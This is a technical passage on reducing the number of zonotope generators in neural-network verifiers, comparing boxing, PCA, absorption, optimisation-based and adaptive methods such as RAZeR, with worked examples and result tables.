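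The box needs no generator for a coordinate in which every surplus generator is zero. This happens with inactive neurons, and in early convolutional layers where a group of neighbouring pixels influences only some of the neurons.

The limit matters most in networks that are wider than their input. In an ACAS Xu network, the zonotope has at most 55 generators after the first hidden layer of 50 neurons. Boxing could remove only five of these, and doing so would discard every relation between the neurons. The convolutional layer in the earlier memory calculation had 32,768 neurons but only 9,626 generators, an order of about 0.29. A full box would have a side for every neuron that is not inactive, possibly more than three times as many generators as the zonotope. Girard's method is therefore of no use in such a layer, even if the generator matrix takes up a lot of memory.

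Storing the box as a vector of n radii instead of n columns avoids the limit only until the next linear layer. That layer generally turns the box into a shape that is not aligned with the axes, so the verifier has to write out its generators, W diag(r), as up to n ordinary columns, as it does for separately stored ReLU errors.

Alternatively, the verifier can enclose the slanted shape in a new box with radii |W| r. This keeps the vector of radii but loses relations between neurons at every layer. In the worked example, the layer that computes x − y and x + y turns the box with radii (0.9, 0.9) into a square standing on one corner, with generators (0.9, 0.9) and (−0.9, 0.9). The new box around this square has radii (1.8, 1.8) and twice the square's area. Without the ReLU steps, ten such layers in a row would give a box 32 times as wide as the exact set in each direction.

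The growth caused by repeatedly transforming a set and enclosing it in a box is called the wrapping effect. Combastel considered replacing the entire set with its interval hull but rejected this because the wrapping effect is usually prohibitive. The observer therefore encloses only the shortest generators in a box and leaves the rest unchanged.

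## Absorbing generators and enclosing them along new axes

A box along the coordinate axes fits badly when the surplus generators point in other directions. A verifier can instead build the box along n other axes. If it uses the directions of generators that it is keeping anyway, each side of the box is parallel to a kept generator and can be added to it, so the reduction adds no new generators.

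### A box along any set of axes

Let B be an invertible n × n matrix whose columns b_1, …, b_n point along the chosen axes. The verifier then works as follows:

1. For each surplus generator g, solve Bv = g. The entries of v are the coordinates of g along the new axes.
2. Add up the absolute values of these coordinates over all surplus generators, entry by entry, to get a vector r.
3. Replace the surplus generators with r_1 b_1, …, r_n b_n, the columns of B diag(r).

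To prove that this is sound, take any point β_1 g_1 + … + β_q g_q that the q surplus generators can produce. Since g_j = B v_j, the point equals Bw, where w = β_1 v_1 + … + β_q v_q. Every factor lies between −1 and 1, so entry i of w is at most r_i in absolute value. It therefore equals γ_i r_i for some γ_i between −1 and 1, and the point equals

γ_1 r_1 b_1 + … + γ_n r_n b_n,

which the new generators can produce. Adding the kept generators to both sets preserves the containment.

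No smaller r would work for the same axes, because some setting of the factors makes entry i of w exactly r_i. The verifier only has to choose the directions of the columns of B, because their lengths don't affect the enclosure. Doubling b_i halves every coordinate along it, so r_i b_i stays the same.

Kopetzki and colleagues write the rule as B · IH(B⁻¹Z), where IH is the interval hull. The verifier transforms the set by B⁻¹, encloses it in an axis-aligned box, and transforms the box back by B. If B is the identity matrix, the result is the coordinate box of Girard's method.

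The proof assumes that Bv equals g exactly, but floating-point rounding leaves a small difference g − Bv, which the verifier also has to cover.

### Principal directions

Kopetzki and colleagues choose the axes by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points spreads out most. The points are the tips of the generators and their negatives. The columns of B are the eigenvectors of SSᵀ, where S is the matrix of surplus generators. These eigenvectors are perpendicular and have length 1, so the inverse of B is its transpose and the verifier does not have to invert a matrix.

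In the five-generator example, the verifier keeps (3, 1) and (1, 2) and encloses (0.5, 0.4), (0.3, −0.3) and (0.1, 0.2). The matrix SSᵀ has the rows (0.35, 0.13) and (0.13, 0.29), and its unit eigenvectors are about (0.78, 0.62) and (−0.62, 0.78). The absolute values of the three enclosed generators' coordinates along these eigenvectors add up to about 0.89 and 0.52. Scaling each eigenvector by its sum gives the new generators, which are about (0.70, 0.55) and (−0.32, 0.41).

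This box fits well because the longest surplus generator, (0.5, 0.4), lies almost exactly along one of its axes. The radius of x − y rises from 3.8 to only 3.87, whereas the coordinate box raises it to 4.8. Both reductions leave four generators.

Unlike the coordinate box, the PCA box can enlarge the interval hull. In the example, the hull's radii grow from 4.9 and 3.9 to 5.02 and 3.96. This could make a stable neuron unstable if a ReLU step follows. The verifier can prevent this by computing the neurons' bounds before the reduction and using them in the ReLU step. The earlier bounds still hold for every value the network can produce, although the reduced zonotope also contains points outside them.

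The advantage of PCA depends on whether the generators have preferred directions. Kopetzki and colleagues tested it on random zonotopes whose generators pointed in all directions with equal probability, reducing each zonotope to order 1. They compared volumes by the n-th root of their ratio, which gives an average ratio per dimension. In 60 dimensions, this average ratio of the PCA enclosure to the coordinate box was 0.924 for zonotopes of order 10 and 0.976 for order 30. In 15 dimensions at order 300, it was 0.999. With so many random generators, the set is about equally wide in every direction, so no choice of axes fits much better than another. The generators in a trained network are not random, so these figures do not show how much PCA would gain there.

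Computing the eigenvectors takes O(n³) time, which is practical for a layer of 1,000 neurons. For the convolutional layer with 32,768 neurons from the earlier memory calculation, the matrix B alone would take about 4.3 GB in single precision, more than three times as much as the generators.

### Lengthening the kept generators

The third choice for B is a set of n kept generators. Each side r_i b_i of the box is then parallel to the kept generator b_i, and the verifier can merge the two into

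(1 + r_i) b_i.

This method removes the surplus generators, lengthens the kept generators that are in B, and leaves the other kept generators unchanged. Krsmanović and colleagues call it Scott and describe it as absorption.

In the example, B has the columns (3, 1) and (1, 2), and the surplus generators are

(0.5, 0.4) = 0.12 · (3, 1) + 0.14 · (1, 2),
(0.3, −0.3) = 0.18 · (3, 1) − 0.24 · (1, 2),
(0.1, 0.2) = 0 · (3, 1) + 0.10 · (1, 2).

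The absolute coordinates add up to 0.30 and 0.48, so the verifier multiplies the kept generators by 1.30 and 1.48. The result has only two generators, (3.9, 1.3) and (1.48, 2.96). The table compares it with the other enclosures and with a version that absorbs (0.5, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.2) but keeps (0.3, −0.3).

| Reduction | Generators | Radius of x | Radius of y | Radius of x − y | Radius of x + y | Area |
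|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4.90 | 3.90 | 3.80 | 8.20 | 37.3 |
| Coordinate box | 4 | 4.90 | 3.90 | 4.80 | 8.80 | 48.4 |
| PCA box | 4 | 5.02 | 3.96 | 3.87 | 8.33 | 39.4 |
| Absorbing two | 3 | 4.90 | 3.90 | 4.08 | 8.20 | 37.6 |
| Absorbing all three | 2 | 5.38 | 4.26 | 4.08 | 9.64 | 38.5 |

Absorbing all three gives a tighter bound on x − y than the coordinate box does, with half as many generators, but a looser bound on x + y. The looser bound comes entirely from absorbing the generator (0.3, −0.3). Its entries cancel, so it contributes nothing to x + y, but absorbing it lengthens two generators that both contribute a lot.

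The area grows by only 3%, while the radius of x + y grows by 18%, because the enlarged set differs from the original mainly in a few sharp corners. A method that minimises volume can therefore produce poor bounds in the direction that the next layer uses.

Absorption also removes fewer generators than boxing does, since shortening the list by s means absorbing s generators but replacing n + s with a full box. To get from five generators to four, the verifier can absorb (0.1, 0.2) without enlarging the set, because it is parallel to (1, 2). To get to three, it can also absorb (0.5, 0.4). With these three generators, the bounds in all four directions in the table are at least as tight as those of the four-generator coordinate box.

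Scott's method chooses which generators to absorb by how much volume absorbing each one would add. Adding a generator with coordinates v in the basis B to the parallelotope spanned by B multiplies its volume by 1 + |v_1| + … + |v_n|. Absorbing the generator instead multiplies the volume by (1 + |v_1|) · … · (1 + |v_n|), which is at least as large. In two dimensions, the two factors differ by |v_1 v_2|. The difference is 0 for the generator (0.1, 0.2), 0.017 for (0.5, 0.4) and 0.043 for (0.3, −0.3), so the method absorbs them in that order. It is zero whenever a generator is parallel to a column of B, just as Girard's score is zero for a generator along a coordinate axis.

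### Nearly parallel kept generators

Absorption can fail badly if the columns of B point in similar directions. Suppose the second kept generator in the example were (3, 1.2) instead of (1, 2). Then

(0.3, −0.3) = 2.1 · (3, 1) − 2.0 · (3, 1.2).

The two kept generators are almost parallel, so a short vector across them can be written only as a large multiple of one minus a large multiple of the other. The rule adds the absolute values of these multiples, so they no longer nearly cancel. Absorbing a generator of length 0.42 makes the kept generators 3.1 and 3.0 times as long, which raises the radius of x from 6.3 to 18.3.

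A good choice of B limits how much its columns lengthen when they absorb a generator. By Cramer's rule, coordinate i of a generator g is the determinant of B with b_i replaced by g, divided by the determinant of B. If B consists of the n generators whose determinant is largest in absolute value, no coordinate exceeds 1 in absolute value. Finding that set exactly takes too long in high dimensions, so Scott's method uses Gauss–Jordan elimination to find an invertible set instead. Even if all coordinates are at most 1 in absolute value, absorbing a single generator could double the length of all n columns.

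Repeated linear maps can make a basis worse for absorbing generators. A map that doubles x and leaves y unchanged turns the perpendicular generators (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (32, 1) and (32, −1) after five applications, which are less than 4 degrees apart. Krsmanović and colleagues observe a similar effect in reachability analysis, where absorption works well while the basis is close to perpendicular but becomes looser as shear builds up. Boxing restores perpendicular generators.

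The experiments cover eleven nonlinear dynamical systems at four different orders each. With Scott's method as the only reduction method, 9 of the 44 computations finished before the sets grew out of control, compared with 18 for PCA and 43 for Girard's method. But on the JET benchmark at order 3, both methods based on coordinate boxes failed, while Scott's method gave a final set about a quarter as wide as the one from PCA.

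These computations reduce the set many times, so small losses can build up. Losses have less chance to build up in a feed-forward network with a handful of layers. But its weight matrices may stretch some directions much more than others, and a single such matrix can make the kept generators nearly parallel.

### Generators that do not span the space

Sometimes there are fewer than n independent generators to absorb into. For example, an inactive neuron has a row of zeros, so no generator extends in its direction. A layer with more neurons than generators also has too few independent ones.

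The verifier can still absorb generators within the subspace they span. It picks as many independent generators as it can, say k, so that every other generator is a combination of these. It then completes B with any n − k vectors that make it invertible, such as coordinate vectors. All the generators have zero coordinates along the added vectors, so those vectors get length zero and can be removed. For example, the generators (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) span only a plane. The last is the sum of the other two, so absorbing it gives (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2). A coordinate box around all three would have three generators and extend outside the plane.

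PCA adapts in the same way. The box has length zero along any eigenvector perpendicular to all the surplus generators, so it has only as many dimensions as those generators span.

The verifier can also keep fewer than k generators in B and complete B with coordinate vectors. It then absorbs the part of each surplus generator that lies along the kept generators and encloses the rest in a box, which adds at most one new generator for each coordinate vector in B.

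No reduction method can enclose a k-dimensional set in a zonotope with fewer than k generators, because such a zonotope has fewer than k dimensions. If the 9,626 generators in the convolutional layer are independent, no zonotope with fewer generators can contain the set, so choosing better axes does not help. To save memory, the verifier has to store the generators more compactly or represent the set differently.

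### Searching for better axes

The change-of-basis rule does not determine which axes are best. Kopetzki and colleagues compare several ways of choosing them. In their comparison, each method replaces the entire zonotope with a parallelotope of order 1, but a verifier can apply the same methods to just the surplus generators.

One way to choose B is to try every set of n independent generators, compute the volume of each resulting parallelotope, and keep the smallest. The number of subsets grows very quickly, reaching 1,947,792 for 36 generators in 6 dimensions. Limiting the search to the longest generators saves time but makes the result less reliable in higher dimensions.

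Line clustering groups the generators by direction instead. It starts with n randomly chosen generators as the axes and assigns each generator to the axis whose line passes closest to its tip. A generator and its negative count as the same direction, since swapping one for the other does not change the zonotope. The method then moves each axis to the line that best fits its group, and repeats both steps until the axes stop moving. Because the result depends on the random start, Kopetzki and colleagues ran it ten times for each zonotope and kept the smallest parallelotope.

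Direct optimisation does not restrict the axes to generator directions. It treats every entry of an n × n matrix C as unknown and minimises the volume |det C|, subject to the parallelotope with generator matrix C containing the zonotope. By the change-of-basis rule, this holds exactly when the absolute values in each row of C⁻¹G add up to at most 1. The problem is not convex, so the solver may stop at a suboptimal solution. Kopetzki and colleagues start the solver from the PCA result.

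The table gives their results for 100 random zonotopes with 36 generators in 6 dimensions. The ratio is again the n-th root of the volume ratio, this time between the enclosure and the original zonotope.

| Method | Average ratio | Largest ratio | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate box | 1.67 | 1.82 | under 0.001 s |
| PCA | 1.59 | 1.65 | 0.001 s |
| Line clustering | 2.47 | 21.79 | 0.18 s |
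| Search over all subsets | 1.45 | 1.49 | 556 s |
| Direct optimisation | 1.39 | 1.45 | 3.4 s |

Clustering was usually worse than the coordinate box. Its median ratio was 1.93, above the largest ratio for the box, and some of its enclosures were far larger. The procedure allows two groups to have nearly parallel axes, which could explain the largest enclosures. Kopetzki and colleagues also tested a hybrid that runs both clustering and PCA and keeps the smaller result. From 10 dimensions upwards, its average ratios matched those of PCA alone, so clustering no longer helped.

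Direct optimisation gave the tightest enclosures in this test, but it has n² unknowns in n dimensions. In 15 dimensions it took 24 to 64 seconds per zonotope. From 20 dimensions up, only PCA and the coordinate box ran in reasonable time. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, the optimisation would have a million unknowns, and a network verifier would have to solve such a problem at every layer where it reduces the zonotope's order.

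### Optimising more than n generators

The proof of the change-of-basis rule does not need B to be square. It only uses the fact that every surplus generator is a combination of the columns of B. Sadraddini and Tedrake (2019), in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*, use this more general form. For two zonotopes with the same centre and generator matrices X and Y, the zonotope of Y contains that of X if there is a matrix Γ with

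X = YΓ,

in which the absolute values in each row add up to at most 1. When X and Y are given, a linear program can find Γ or show that none exists.

If the columns of Y are independent, at most one Γ satisfies the equation, and the test is exact. If Y has more columns than dimensions, many Γ can satisfy it, and the test may fail even when the containment holds. Sadraddini and Tedrake give a three-dimensional example in which the inner zonotope has to shrink by 0.85% before the test succeeds. They also tested more than 10,000 random zonotopes in 3 to 10 dimensions, and the required shrinkage was below 1% in nearly 98% of cases and never above 10%. They expect larger losses in higher dimensions but could not check, because the exact comparison requires listing vertices or faces.

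They then turn the test into a reduction method. Given X and a chosen number of generators, the program looks for a matrix Y and the smallest δ such that

X = YΓ_0 and Y = XΓ_1 + Δ.

The absolute values in each row of Γ_0 and Γ_1 must sum to at most 1, and those in each row of Δ to at most δ. The equation for X guarantees that the new zonotope contains the old one, and the equation for Y guarantees that it stays inside the old one enlarged by δ in every coordinate. So δ is an upper bound on the Hausdorff distance between the two sets, measured by the largest difference in any coordinate. The user can ask for any number of generators, whereas the parallelotope methods always produce n.

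The problem is non-convex because both matrices in the product YΓ_0 are unknown. Sadraddini and Tedrake therefore start from an initial guess and improve it through a series of linear programs, each of which can change the entries of Y only slightly. Their example reduces 12 generators to 4 in two dimensions.

For an ACAS Xu layer with 50 neurons, reducing 305 generators to 100 this way would involve about 71,000 unknowns in each linear program in the series. For 1,000 neurons, reducing 4,000 generators to 2,000 would involve about 20 million in each.

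### How few generators could be enough

The methods above say little about how good a reduction could be in principle. For a precise answer, fix a relative accuracy ε and ask how many generators a zonotope Q needs so that

Q ⊆ Z ⊆ (1 + ε)Q,

where all the sets have their centre at the origin. The radius of Z in a direction u is |g_1 · u| + … + |g_h · u|, so Q has to match this sum to within a factor of 1 + ε in every direction at once.

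Jean Bourgain, Joram Lindenstrauss and Vitali Milman proved in 1989 that the number of generators needed grows only slightly faster than the dimension, however many generators Z has. Michel Talagrand soon improved the bound to a constant times n log n / ε². *The Vector Balancing Constant for Zonotopes* (2022) lists as an open conjecture that a constant times n/ε² generators are always enough. The corresponding statement is true if sums of squares replace the sums of absolute values.

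A reduction of this quality would avoid the worst losses of boxing. In the earlier example with 1,000 coordinates and random signs, boxing made a generator's contribution to the next layer about 40 times as large. The set (1 + ε)Q contains Z and is at most 1 + ε times as wide as Z in any direction, so no later linear layer could increase the loss beyond that factor.

But this number of generators is small only compared with very long lists. For 1,000 neurons and ε = 0.5, n log n / ε² is about 27,600, or an order of about 28, even if the unknown constant is 1. For a layer of 50 neurons it is about 780, more than the 305 generators that an ACAS Xu network produces without reduction. Some zonotopes may need far fewer, but the theorems do not guarantee it.

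Higher accuracy also requires more segments. *Isoperimetric problems for zonotopes* (2022) gives a bound on the number of equal-length segments needed to approximate a ball. In a fixed dimension d, the number needed for error ε grows roughly as ε to the power −2(d − 1)/(d + 2), apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving the error therefore takes about 1.4 times as many segments in two dimensions and 3.7 times as many in 50.

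Verification also requires a proof that the approximation has the claimed accuracy. If Q ⊆ Z ⊆ (1 + ε)Q, then (1 + ε)Q is a sound replacement for Z. But a program that draws generators at random and lengthens them may produce a Q that is too small in some direction, and (1 + ε)Q would then leave out part of Z. A high probability of success does not prove that (1 + ε)Q contains Z, and checking some directions does not rule out a failure in the others.

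Checking all directions is hard in general. *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (2026) proves that algorithms in the oracle model, which can examine the sets only through queries, cannot approximate zonotope containment to within a factor better than the order of √(d/log d), where d is the dimension. For 1,000 dimensions this expression is about 12, much larger than the 1.5 in the example above.

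A verifier has the generators themselves, so this limit does not apply to it directly. If the generators of Q span those of Z, the verifier can use the linear program of Sadraddini and Tedrake to find a Γ with G = QΓ whose largest row sum s is as small as possible. The set sQ then certainly contains Z, however Q was chosen. The random choice of Q can only affect tightness, since s may exceed 1 + ε. However, with 27,600 generators in Q and more in Z, Γ would have more than 760 million entries.

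## Choosing which generators to reduce and by which method

A verifier that reduces a zonotope has to choose which generators to keep and whether to box or absorb the rest. The best choice depends on the error measure. The table compares the reductions of the five-generator example under three common measures. The last column gives the sum of the radii of the next layer's two neurons, x − y and x + y.

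| Reduction | Generators | Area | Sum of hull radii | Hausdorff distance | Sum of next-layer radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 37.3 | 8.80 | 0 | 12.00 |
| Coordinate box | 4 | 48.4 | 8.80 | 0.75 | 13.60 |
| PCA box | 4 | 39.4 | 8.98 | 0.17 | 12.20 |
| Absorbing two | 3 | 37.6 | 8.80 | 0.26 | 12.28 |
| Absorbing all three | 2 | 38.5 | 9.64 | 1.02 | 13.72 |

The coordinate box has by far the largest area, but its interval hull is as tight as the original's. Absorbing all three generators barely increases the area but gives the worst result on every other measure.

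### Volume, hull radius and Hausdorff distance

The volume of a zonotope in n dimensions is 2^n times a sum of determinants, one for every choice of n generators. For an ACAS Xu layer with 305 generators in 50 dimensions, the sum has more than 10^57 terms. Kopetzki and colleagues therefore compare a reduced set with the original only in low dimensions. In 10 or more dimensions, they divide the reduced set's volume by that of the coordinate box.

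An invertible linear map multiplies any two volumes by the same factor, so their ratio does not change. The ratio therefore does not indicate whether the added volume lies in directions that the next layer uses. In a layer with more neurons than generators, the ratio is undefined because the zonotope is flat and has zero volume.

Volumes also exaggerate small differences in width in high dimensions. In 60 dimensions, a PCA box that is on average about 8% narrower per dimension than the coordinate box (a ratio of 0.924) has less than 1% of its volume.

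The hull radius takes little compute, and it determines the bounds that a ReLU step uses. But boxing never changes it, so losing the relations between neurons doesn't affect the radius until a linear layer has mixed those neurons.

If the Hausdorff distance is d, the radius of a next-layer neuron with weight vector w grows by at most d times the Euclidean length of w, whatever the direction of w. For the coordinate box in the example, this limit is 0.75 · √2 ≈ 1.06, while the actual increases are 1.0 for x − y and 0.6 for x + y. The limit can be pessimistic when no neuron's weight vector points in the worst direction. Estimating the distance by sampling directions is not safe because it gives only a lower bound, as Sadraddini and Tedrake point out.

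An error measure can also determine how many generators to remove. Wetzlinger and colleagues limit the Hausdorff distance between the original and the reduced set instead of fixing the order in advance. The verifier can then remove many generators when they are short and few when removing them would add a large error.

### Comparisons on single zonotopes

Kopetzki and colleagues repeated their six-dimensional comparison in other dimensions and at other orders. The table gives average volume ratios per dimension, relative to the coordinate box, so a value above 1 means a looser enclosure than the box. The times are for 15 dimensions and order 15.

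| Method | 10 dimensions, order 5 | 15 dimensions, order 5 | 15 dimensions, order 15 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate box | 1 | 1 | 1 | under 0.001 s |
| PCA | 0.933 | 0.930 | 0.978 | 0.001 s |
| Direct optimisation | 0.847 | 0.848 | 0.915 | 31 s |
| Factored optimisation | 0.798 | 0.823 | 0.977 | 67 s |
| Search among long generators | 0.894 | 0.956 | 1.232 | 289 s |
| Search with a shortlist | 0.897 | 0.970 | 1.246 | 3.7 s |

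Factored optimisation minimises the same volume as direct optimisation, but it writes the unknown matrix as a product of two orthogonal matrices and a diagonal one. This avoids inverting a matrix that may be nearly singular. The search among long generators tries every set of axes formed from the n + 8 longest generators. The version of this search with a shortlist computes volumes only for the n + 3 sets with the largest determinants.

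The searches did well with few generators and badly with many. At order 15 in 15 dimensions, a ratio of 1.232 corresponds to about 23 times the volume of the coordinate box. A random zonotope with many generators is nearly round, and perpendicular axes enclose a round set most tightly, but axes taken from the zonotope's generators are generally not perpendicular.

In three dimensions, an exhaustive search is practical and gave the tightest results. At order 6, its average ratio to the original volume was 1.18, compared with 1.20 for direct optimisation, 1.28 for PCA and 1.33 for the coordinate box. Direct optimisation was less reliable there. At order 4, its median ratio was 1.15 but its worst was 5.04.

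All these figures are for reductions to order 1, and losses can be far smaller in applications. *Robust explicit model predictive control for hybrid linear systems with parameter uncertainties* (2023) compares reduction methods on a model of a pendulum that can hit a wall, and reports volume errors below 2% for two methods that minimise volume. Yang and Scott's *A comparison of zonotope order reduction techniques* (2018) is another comparison from control theory.

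Kopetzki and colleagues did not include Scott's absorption method in their tests. They also reduced each set only once, whereas a verifier may reduce its set at every layer, and each reduction changes the generators that the next one starts from.

### Switching methods during a computation

*Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of method as a sequence of decisions. The paper applies this approach to a monitor that checks whether a five-joint robot arm has entered a forbidden region. The sensors are imprecise, so the monitor represents the arm's possible positions by a zonotope, and each measurement adds generators.

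Whenever the zonotope exceeds a size limit, the monitor can apply Girard's, Combastel's, Scott's or the PCA method. To choose a method, it simulates the coming steps under different sequences of methods and compares the resulting interval hulls with that of an unreduced copy. It applies only the first method of the best sequence, and searches again at the next step. Future measurements are not yet available, so the monitor extrapolates them linearly from earlier ones, and a wrong prediction can only make the set looser.

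The table gives median results from 20 simulated runs with a size limit of 150. The hull error is the sum of squared differences between the reduced and unreduced hull radii. A false alarm is a warning that the unreduced set would not have triggered.

| Choice of method | Hull error | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Always Scott | 7.6 × 10^7 | 39.7% |
| Always PCA | 0.14 | 62.1% |
| Always Girard | 6.7 × 10^−4 | 32.6% |
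| Always Combastel | 6.4 × 10^−4 | 29.7% |
| Best for the current step | 2.6 × 10^−7 | 1.96% |
| Best over five steps | 1.6 × 10^−7 | 1.78% |

Most of the improvement came from switching between methods, and looking further ahead added little. The policies chose Scott's method about 85% of the time, even though its hull error was very large when the monitor used it alone. Krsmanović and colleagues suggest that an occasional Girard or PCA step keeps the generators in a shape that suits absorption.

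PCA had a much smaller hull error than Scott's method but caused more false alarms. Because the hull error involves squaring, a few extremely large sets can dominate it, while each false alarm counts only once. A method that produces extremely large sets in rare cases can therefore have a larger hull error but fewer false alarms than one that is slightly too loose most of the time.

The search takes time because it simulates the future. On a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, it could only just keep up with ten measurements per second, so Krsmanović and colleagues trained small neural networks to imitate its choices. Using one network raised the false-alarm rate to 5.08%. Using a vote among three, with a short search when they disagreed, brought it back to 1.79%.

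### Comparing the costs for each generator

RAZeR replaces the simulation with a formula and makes a separate choice for each generator. Krsmanović and colleagues compare the cost of boxing a generator with the cost of absorbing it. Let M be the matrix of the next linear map, B the matrix of basis generators that can absorb others, and v the coordinates of a surplus generator g in that basis, so that g = Bv. After the map, g contributes the following amounts to the sum of the radii:

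- ‖Mg‖₁ if the verifier keeps it,
- ‖ |M| |g| ‖₁ if the verifier boxes it,
- ‖ |MB| |v| ‖₁ if the verifier absorbs it.

Absorption loses cancellation as boxing does, but it splits g into multiples of the basis generators instead of entries along the coordinate axes. RAZeR absorbs g if the third amount is smaller than the second. If too many generators remain, it applies Girard's method to the whole list.

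In the five-generator example, M has the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), and B has the columns (3, 1) and (1, 2). M maps these columns to (2, 4) and (−1, 3). The absolute values of their entries add up to 6 and 4, so absorbing a generator with coordinates v contributes 6|v_1| + 4|v_2|. The generator (0.5, 0.4) has coordinates (0.12, 0.14), so it contributes 0.72 + 0.56 = 1.28.

| Generator | Kept | Boxed | Absorbed |
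|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.4) | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.28 |
| (0.3, −0.3) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.04 |
| (0.1, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

RAZeR absorbs (0.5, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.2), but not (0.3, −0.3). This leaves three generators, which is within the target of four, so it can stop there. The next-layer radii add up to 12.28, compared with 13.6 after boxing all three surplus generators and 13.72 after absorbing them all. The PCA box gives a sum of 12.20, but it needs four generators and is not one of RAZeR's options.

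For a fixed basis and one linear map, these contributions add up, so choosing the option with the smaller contribution for each surplus generator is at least as good as treating them all alike. The final Girard step can remove this advantage. With a target of two generators, it would box all three remaining ones, including the lengthened basis generators, and produce the interval hull. The next-layer sum would then be 17.6, compared with 13.72 for Scott's method with the same number of generators.

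When the next map is unknown, RAZeR uses the identity matrix in the absorption formula. Boxing would then appear to have no penalty, so RAZeR assigns it a penalty of τ‖g‖₁, where the user chooses τ. A larger τ makes RAZeR absorb more generators. With τ = 0.1, it makes the same choices in the example as it does with the exact map.

### Results on dynamical systems

Krsmanović and colleagues tested RAZeR on eleven nonlinear systems, and it completed all 44 computations. Girard's method failed on one and Combastel's on five, while PCA and Scott's method failed on most. RAZeR matched or beat the best of these four methods in 82% of cases, and a user would not know in advance which of the four was best. RAZeR took about 10% more time on average.

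The gains varied widely. On the ROES scenario at order 3, RAZeR's final set was about a third as wide as the set from Girard's method, the only other method to finish. At order 20, the two sets differed by less than 1%. On BIO, GENE and LOVO, RAZeR and Girard's method gave nearly the same result at every order, so some of the 82% are ties.

RAZeR did badly on ROBE and JET. At order 3, its error measure was 7.5 times that of Combastel's method on ROBE and 5.8 times that of Scott's on JET. Krsmanović and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate predictions of the next map, since the behaviour of a nonlinear system changes from one step to the next. Results from the version with τ, which does not use a predicted map, support this explanation. With τ = 0.2, that version was about 18 times as tight as standard RAZeR on ROBE and 4 times as tight on JET.

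No single τ worked best in every scenario. Heavy absorption worked better on JET, where τ = 10 nearly matched Scott's method. Across all scenarios, however, only 24 of 44 computations finished with τ = 10, while all 44 finished with τ between 0.05 and 0.2.

RAZeR often matched or beat versions of the predictive controller adapted to these systems. It was on average 5 times as fast as the fastest of these and 100 times as fast as one that predicted five steps ahead. The controller's behaviour helps explain why a formula can replace it. It mostly chose Scott's method while absorption enlarged the set only slightly relative to the generators' total size, and other methods once absorption enlarged it more.

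### What changes in a neural network

Krsmanović and colleagues name network verification as a suitable application for RAZeR, but none of their test systems is a neural network. If the verifier reduces the set after a ReLU step, M is the next weight matrix W, which is known exactly, so the inaccurate predictions that they blame for RAZeR's results on ROBE and JET cannot occur.

RAZeR also never prefers to absorb a new ReLU error, since boxing one before the next linear layer costs nothing.

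If the verifier reduces the set before the ReLU step, M becomes WD, where D is the diagonal matrix of activation slopes computed from the bounds before the reduction. Suppose x in the example belongs to an active neuron, with slope 1, and y to an unstable one, with slope 0.25. The extra radius from boxing each of the three surplus generators then falls from 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. A smaller slope shrinks y's effect on the next layer, so boxing loses less of the cancellation between x and y, and at slope 0 it loses none.

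The slopes of the following ReLU step also matter, but M does not include them. RAZeR sums the radii of all neurons in the next layer, even though some may be inactive regardless of the reduction. A verifier could find many of these neurons by first passing boxes through the network, then delete their rows from M. It would also have to give extra weight to neurons that are only just stable, which the plain sum of radii does not do.

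In high dimensions, finding the coordinates v takes much longer than computing the boxing amounts. For the boxing amounts, the verifier can add up the absolute weights in each column of M once and use the totals for every generator. With 1,000 neurons and 2,000 surplus generators, finding v takes more than 2 billion multiplications, while the next linear layer would need 3 billion to transform all 3,000 generators without any reduction. The 10% overhead on small dynamical systems therefore does not apply to wide layers, where this kind of reduction would have to save time over several later layers to make up for its own running time.

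Absorption may often be a poor choice. Suppose the entries of all generators are drawn independently from a normal distribution, and each weight is randomly 1 or −1. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, a surplus generator typically has a coordinate of about 1 along each of 1,000 randomly chosen basis generators. Absorbing it then adds roughly 37 times as much to the next layer's radii as boxing it does, and this factor grows with the square root of the layer's width. A better basis would reduce the factor, and the generators in a trained network are not random. But absorption is likely to be worthwhile only for generators that lie close to a few of the basis generators, and it is unclear how common these are.

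### Reducing with the specification in mind

If the safe outputs are the vectors z with Az ≤ b, the matrix M can be A instead of the next layer. Krsmanović and colleagues suggest this choice so that the reduction loses as little as possible in the directions the proof depends on, but they did not test it. For a classifier with ten classes, A has nine rows, each of which subtracts the correct class's score from another class's score.

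Suppose x and y in the example are the network's outputs and the property is x < y. Then A has the single row (1, −1), and the radius of x + y no longer matters. The generator (0.3, −0.3) contributes 0.6 to the radius of x − y whether the verifier keeps, boxes or absorbs it. Absorbing all three surplus generators now gives a radius of 4.08, no larger than absorbing two, and leaves only two generators. If x − y is centred at −4.1, its upper bound is −0.02, which proves the property. The coordinate box has twice as many generators and a radius of 4.8, so its upper bound is 0.7 and the proof fails.

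At the output, a verifier can multiply the generators by A and read off the bounds, so it has no reason to reduce the set. The idea is more useful in earlier layers. Before the last linear layer, with weight matrix W, the right choice is M = AW. Further back, M also has to include the slopes and weights of the layers in between. Those slopes depend on bounds that the verifier has not yet computed, but it can estimate the slopes from a quick pass with boxes, and poor estimates affect only the tightness of the result.

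The product of slopes and weights is a linear approximation of the rest of the network, so it leaves out the abstraction errors that arise when a reduction makes a later neuron unstable. A reduction aimed only at the output could loosen the bounds on hidden neurons that seem unimportant for the property, and the errors added there would still reach the output.

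## Generator caps in verifiers for feed-forward networks and transformers

A verifier can apply any of these reductions within its existing loop over the layers. Some verifiers use no reduction, and others keep the number of generators low by removing inputs or neurons before they produce any.

### The loop with a cap

With a cap of N generators, a verifier repeats four steps for every hidden layer:

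1. Apply the linear layer to the centre and the generators.
2. Compute each neuron's bounds.
3. Enclose the activation function, which adds an error generator for each neuron that a straight line does not match exactly.
4. If the list now has more than N generators, delete zero generators, merge parallel ones, and box or absorb others until N are left.

The verifier then applies the output layer and checks the property. It can skip the fourth step in the last hidden layer, since only the output layer follows and that layer is usually small.

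The cap limits the number of generators in the set that enters each linear layer. Between the third and fourth steps, the set can have one extra generator per neuron, unless the verifier stores the new errors as a vector of lengths until it reduces the set.

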